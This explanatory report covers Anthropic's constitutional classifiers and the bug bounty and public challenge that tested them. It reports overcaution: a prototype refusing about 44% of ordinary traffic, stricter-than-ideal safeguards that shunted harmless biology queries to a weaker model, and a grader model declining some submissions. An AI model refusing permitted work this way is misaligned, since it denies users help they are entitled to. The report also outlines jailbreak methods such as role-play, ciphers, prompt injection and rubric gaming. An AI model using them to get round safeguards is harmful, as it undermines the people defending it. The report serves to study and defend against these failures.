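This is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust and the attempts were independent, the new one would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The tests also differed. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers sample questions with their rubrics. It also raised the top reward to \$35,000, which should have made the newer systems harder to defend.

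The bounty may also miss the strongest attackers. Expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The conference's abstract for the paper describes that cascade as the production-grade system and gives its figures, a 5.4-fold reduction in computing and a 0.036% refusal rate, so accounts of the paper may differ depending on which version they are based on.

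### In Anthropic's products

Anthropic has used such filters in its products since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The production refusal rates in the 2026 paper come from the first week after each version of the classifiers went live, so the company evidently replaced them more than once.

Over-refusal was again a problem with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in 2026 with classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. In its launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards to be stricter than ideal and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. A flagged biology request leads to a *fallback*, a switch to a less capable model. The user may still get an answer, though probably a worse one, and a count of outright refusals would not reflect this drop in quality.

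Anthropic loosened these safeguards on 7 August 2026. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company expected users to notice this mainly in everyday questions, such as those about symptoms or laboratory results. *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, a report by the news site The Next Web, describes the change as a careful bet. Because the 85% figure is relative, it doesn't show how many harmless questions still trigger a fallback, but it implies that the earlier settings caught many.

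Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the next version, Fable 5.1. Part of that improvement comes from a rule change that lets the model help users find software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. In biology, Anthropic set up an access programme with the US government.

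## What did human attackers find, and how did outsiders judge the work?

The automated evaluations used attacks that Anthropic already knew how to build. The company ran a bug bounty for selected participants, and then a week-long public challenge in February 2025, to see what other attacks people would invent.

### The bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran the bounty over two months with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They invited 405 people from 800 applications, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. The group included academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. The team estimates that 183 of them were active, which it defined as sending at least 15 queries and having at least three blocked.

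Participants knew how the system was built. They had ten CBRN questions and could earn up to \$15,000 per report, depending on how many questions their jailbreak got Claude to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. A novice misusing the model would have no such help. Anthropic paid \$95,000 in total.

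The paper's "over 3,000 hours" of red teaming is the low end of an estimate. Nobody recorded working time directly, so the team divided its usage logs into equal intervals and counted each interval in which a participant sent at least one query. It chose the interval length whose totals best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

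Even the low end could be too high, because people may overstate their hours. The team paid \$50 per survey response whatever the answer, which removed one reason to exaggerate. Excluding queries sent too fast for a human changed the mean by less than 150 hours, so automated queries seem to matter less.

### What the best reports achieved

Participants submitted 113 reports. The team set aside 28 that were not applicable, attacked the wrong subject or had been replaced by a resubmission. No report contained answers to all ten questions with half the detail a helpful-only model gives, but nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required the same detail as a helpful-only model, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports.

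The questions differed greatly in difficulty. At half detail, only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. The choice of questions therefore strongly affects the result, and Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a fault in the deployment software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The team doesn't count this against the classifiers, since the output classifier had recognised the harmful content. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have obtained the information.

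Most of the top reports exploited the grading. Some participants swapped a dangerous question for a harmless one about a similar process, so that the answer would share technical terms with the rubric. Others asked for very long answers. One submission scored 8 out of 12 with a single prompt that never named the dangerous substance, while a helpful-only model's answers to the original question averaged 9.2. The researchers read that submission and judged it less useful for the harmful task than a helpful-only model's answer.

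The scores therefore overstate how much dangerous information people obtained. But participants put some of their time into beating the rubric rather than the classifiers, so the hours overstate how hard they tried to extract usable instructions. Anthropic also paid for half-detailed answers, which gave participants little reason to look for a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that bigger incentives might have produced one.

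The better evidence for the classifiers is that none of the successful reports relied on an established universal technique such as many-shot jailbreaking, which works on models without classifiers even when the request is openly harmful. Most of the people invited had jailbreaking experience, and survey responses show that some tried well-known template attacks.

Part of this robustness probably came from blocking too much, since the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, took part in the bounty. He said the system often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint of Will Douglas Heaven's *MIT Technology Review* article.

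### What the results imply for a fifty-step project

To relate the bounty to real danger, Sharma and colleagues used their toy model of a multi-step project. They started from their most successful participant, who got full detail on six questions out of ten. An attacker in the model therefore has a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. At the model's success rates of 0.95 and 0.5, the average chance of completing a step is

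$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

With an unguarded model, a 50-step project succeeds about 7.7% of the time ($0.95^{50}$). With the classifiers, it succeeds about twice in a million tries ($0.77^{50}$). The reduction is

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000.$$

The paper reports a median reduction of $10^5$, which is larger than the formula above gives, probably because the median describes a typical attacker while the formula uses the average chance of success. A typical attacker gets half-detailed answers at 20 of the 50 steps, which cuts the chance of success by a factor of $(0.95/0.5)^{20}$, or about 376,000. A few lucky attackers get far fewer poor answers, and their much better chances raise the average.

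Both numbers depend on the length of the project. With ten steps, the same assumptions give only an eightfold reduction, from about 60% to 7%.

Both also assume that steps succeed or fail independently and cannot be retried. Suppose an attacker notices each failed step and can try it once more with a fresh answer. The chance of completing a step rises to 0.9975 without the classifiers and to about 0.947 with them. Over 50 steps, the reduction falls from 36,000-fold to about 13-fold. This scenario favors the attacker, since a novice may not know which step went wrong, but some recovery from errors is likely.

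Assuming independence also fails to account for universal jailbreaks, which give full detail at every step. If one attacker in a thousand had a universal jailbreak, the average reduction could not exceed a thousandfold, however long the project was.

Sharma and colleagues consider the 60% figure generous to attackers because it comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who had feedback and an imperfect grader to exploit. The model supports their general point that small losses of detail add up over a long project, but not a particular number such as $10^5$.

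### The public challenge

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A graph in the results also shows 339 people passing the first question, so Anthropic's count may leave out people who never got past it.

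Anthropic offered no money at first. On 5 February it announced prizes of \$10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and \$20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

By then, people had already claimed rapid progress. On the first day, VentureBeat reported that a bug in the interface let users advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Reaching a later level this way was not evidence that the classifiers had failed. One of these users was Pliny the Liberator, a prolific and well-known jailbreaker, who later described running into the bug in a podcast interview summarised in Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*. Anthropic doesn't mention the bug in its account of the results, but states that nobody passed all eight levels during the first five days.

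On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants passed every level. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's jailbreak borderline because the method needed considerable changes for some questions and parts of the answer supplied in advance for the last one. The other two entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak as the contest defined it. One of them, Valen Tagliabue, was the first to finish. Anthropic added prizes for the two entrants who had not won the original ones, which brought the total to \$55,000.

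| | Bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Questions | Ten on CBRN weapons | Eight on chemical weapons |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Feedback | Usually one round before a resubmission | Automated grader during the contest |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |
| Paid out | \$95,000 | \$55,000 |

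The different outcomes don't show that the challenge's classifiers were weaker. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The systems, questions and feedback also differed.

The challenge showed that a universal jailbreak was possible. Successful entrants used role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model receives), and ciphers and other encodings to get past the output classifier. The team had trained the input classifier to catch coded communication, so the success of ciphers shows a gap in that defence.

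### The grader and the contest rules

To decide whether someone had passed a level, Anthropic prompted Claude to compare the answer with one from an internal model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

This probably made little difference. Most affected users ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. But the 0.26% isn't a full error rate, since rerunning the grader wouldn't reveal mistakes it makes consistently.

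Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than real misuse. Participants could check each answer with the grader, but a real attacker would have to test it by following the instructions, which is slower and harder. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged all week, while in ordinary use it could fix weaknesses as they appeared and investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

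Both reasons are sound, but real attackers have advantages that the contestants lacked. They have no one-week deadline, and those who cannot find a jailbreak may be able to copy someone else's. It therefore matters a great deal how quickly Anthropic could detect and fix a new jailbreak, which the challenge did not test.

Anthropic wanted the attacks partly as data for improving the system before using it in its products. It later announced another HackerOne bounty for an updated version that it had not yet deployed publicly. It presents that programme as part of its preparation for AI Safety Level 3.

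### What journalists and researchers made of it

Early coverage mostly repeated Anthropic's figures, with some errors. SecurityInfoWatch's reprint states that nobody got Claude to answer more than five of the ten questions. That is true only of single reports held to the full-detail standard; nine reports passed six at half detail. VentureBeat describes the 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks as training data, but Anthropic used them to test the system. If they had been training data, the 4.4% success rate would be much weaker evidence about new attacks.

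The classifiers are separate programs that leave the guarded model unchanged, but TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* describes them as a way to instil human-like values in a language model. The article also reports that successful jailbreaks fell by more than 80%. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, which is a drop of about 82 percentage points, or a 95% reduction.

On 9 February Jan Leike, an Anthropic employee and co-author of the paper, posted that someone had passed all eight levels of the challenge but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) added his statement to its earlier article. Four days later, Anthropic announced that someone had found one.

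The researchers Heaven interviewed commented before that result. Robey said that Anthropic's method was "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries" and that evaluations on this scale were rare. He developed SmoothLLM, a defence that adds random noise to disrupt attacks. He recommended surrounding a model with several overlapping defences.

Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales predicted that users could easily get past the classifiers by writing in a cipher. Ciphers were among the most successful strategies, but getting past the classifiers was harder than he predicted, and nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day.

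Dennis Klinkhammer of FOM University of Applied Sciences in Cologne praised the use of synthetic data, which lets developers update a defence quickly as attacks change. The advantage is plausible, and the authors say they adapted their classifiers quickly during development, but neither contest measured this benefit.

In the same article, Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, said that Anthropic was not calling the system bulletproof. He wanted jailbreaks to take enough effort to deter most people. By that standard, one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work is a respectable result. But those hours were spread across 339 people, so the total doesn't show how long a skilled attacker needs. The 27-hour average from the 2026 red teaming of the older design is a better guide.

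### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

On the day Anthropic published the paper, the software developer Willison objected to the bounty's goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues had chosen that goal because they had in mind novices, who would need nearly every answer.

That is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the worst failures, but not to ignore other jailbreaks, because an expert may need only a few answers. The abstract mentions only that no universal jailbreak emerged, but the paper also reports partial successes, so readers can judge the nine reports that passed six questions at half detail.

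Willison also put the challenge's first question to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it answered. This is weak evidence about how R1 would respond to the other questions, because it was only one question and the one that most contestants passed. Still, a company's safeguards can do little to stop people from getting the same information from another company's model.

The disagreement resumed in June 2026 over computer security. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws.

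Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, argued that this was not a jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems but had agreed to fix it, which is what people defending software need. The case doesn't apply directly to CBRN weapons, where a single answer may be less useful. But it shows that a government may act on a narrow jailbreak even when the developer considers it minor.

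After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale could address Willison's objection better than simply classing jailbreaks as universal or non-universal, because it can account for partial failures that still matter.

### How independent were the tests?

The attackers in both contests were outsiders, but Anthropic chose the questions, supplied the grader and decided which jailbreaks were universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same counts for the challenge, but HackerOne ran it with Anthropic.

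The UK government's AI Safety Institute and the companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan attacked other prototypes. Anthropic thanks them in its announcement but doesn't give their results. Some of the paper's authors work at Haize Labs. Pliny called for open-sourcing the data from the public challenge. That would let other researchers check the grading and the decisions about which jailbreaks were universal, but it could be dangerous to publish the successful attacks and their answers in full.
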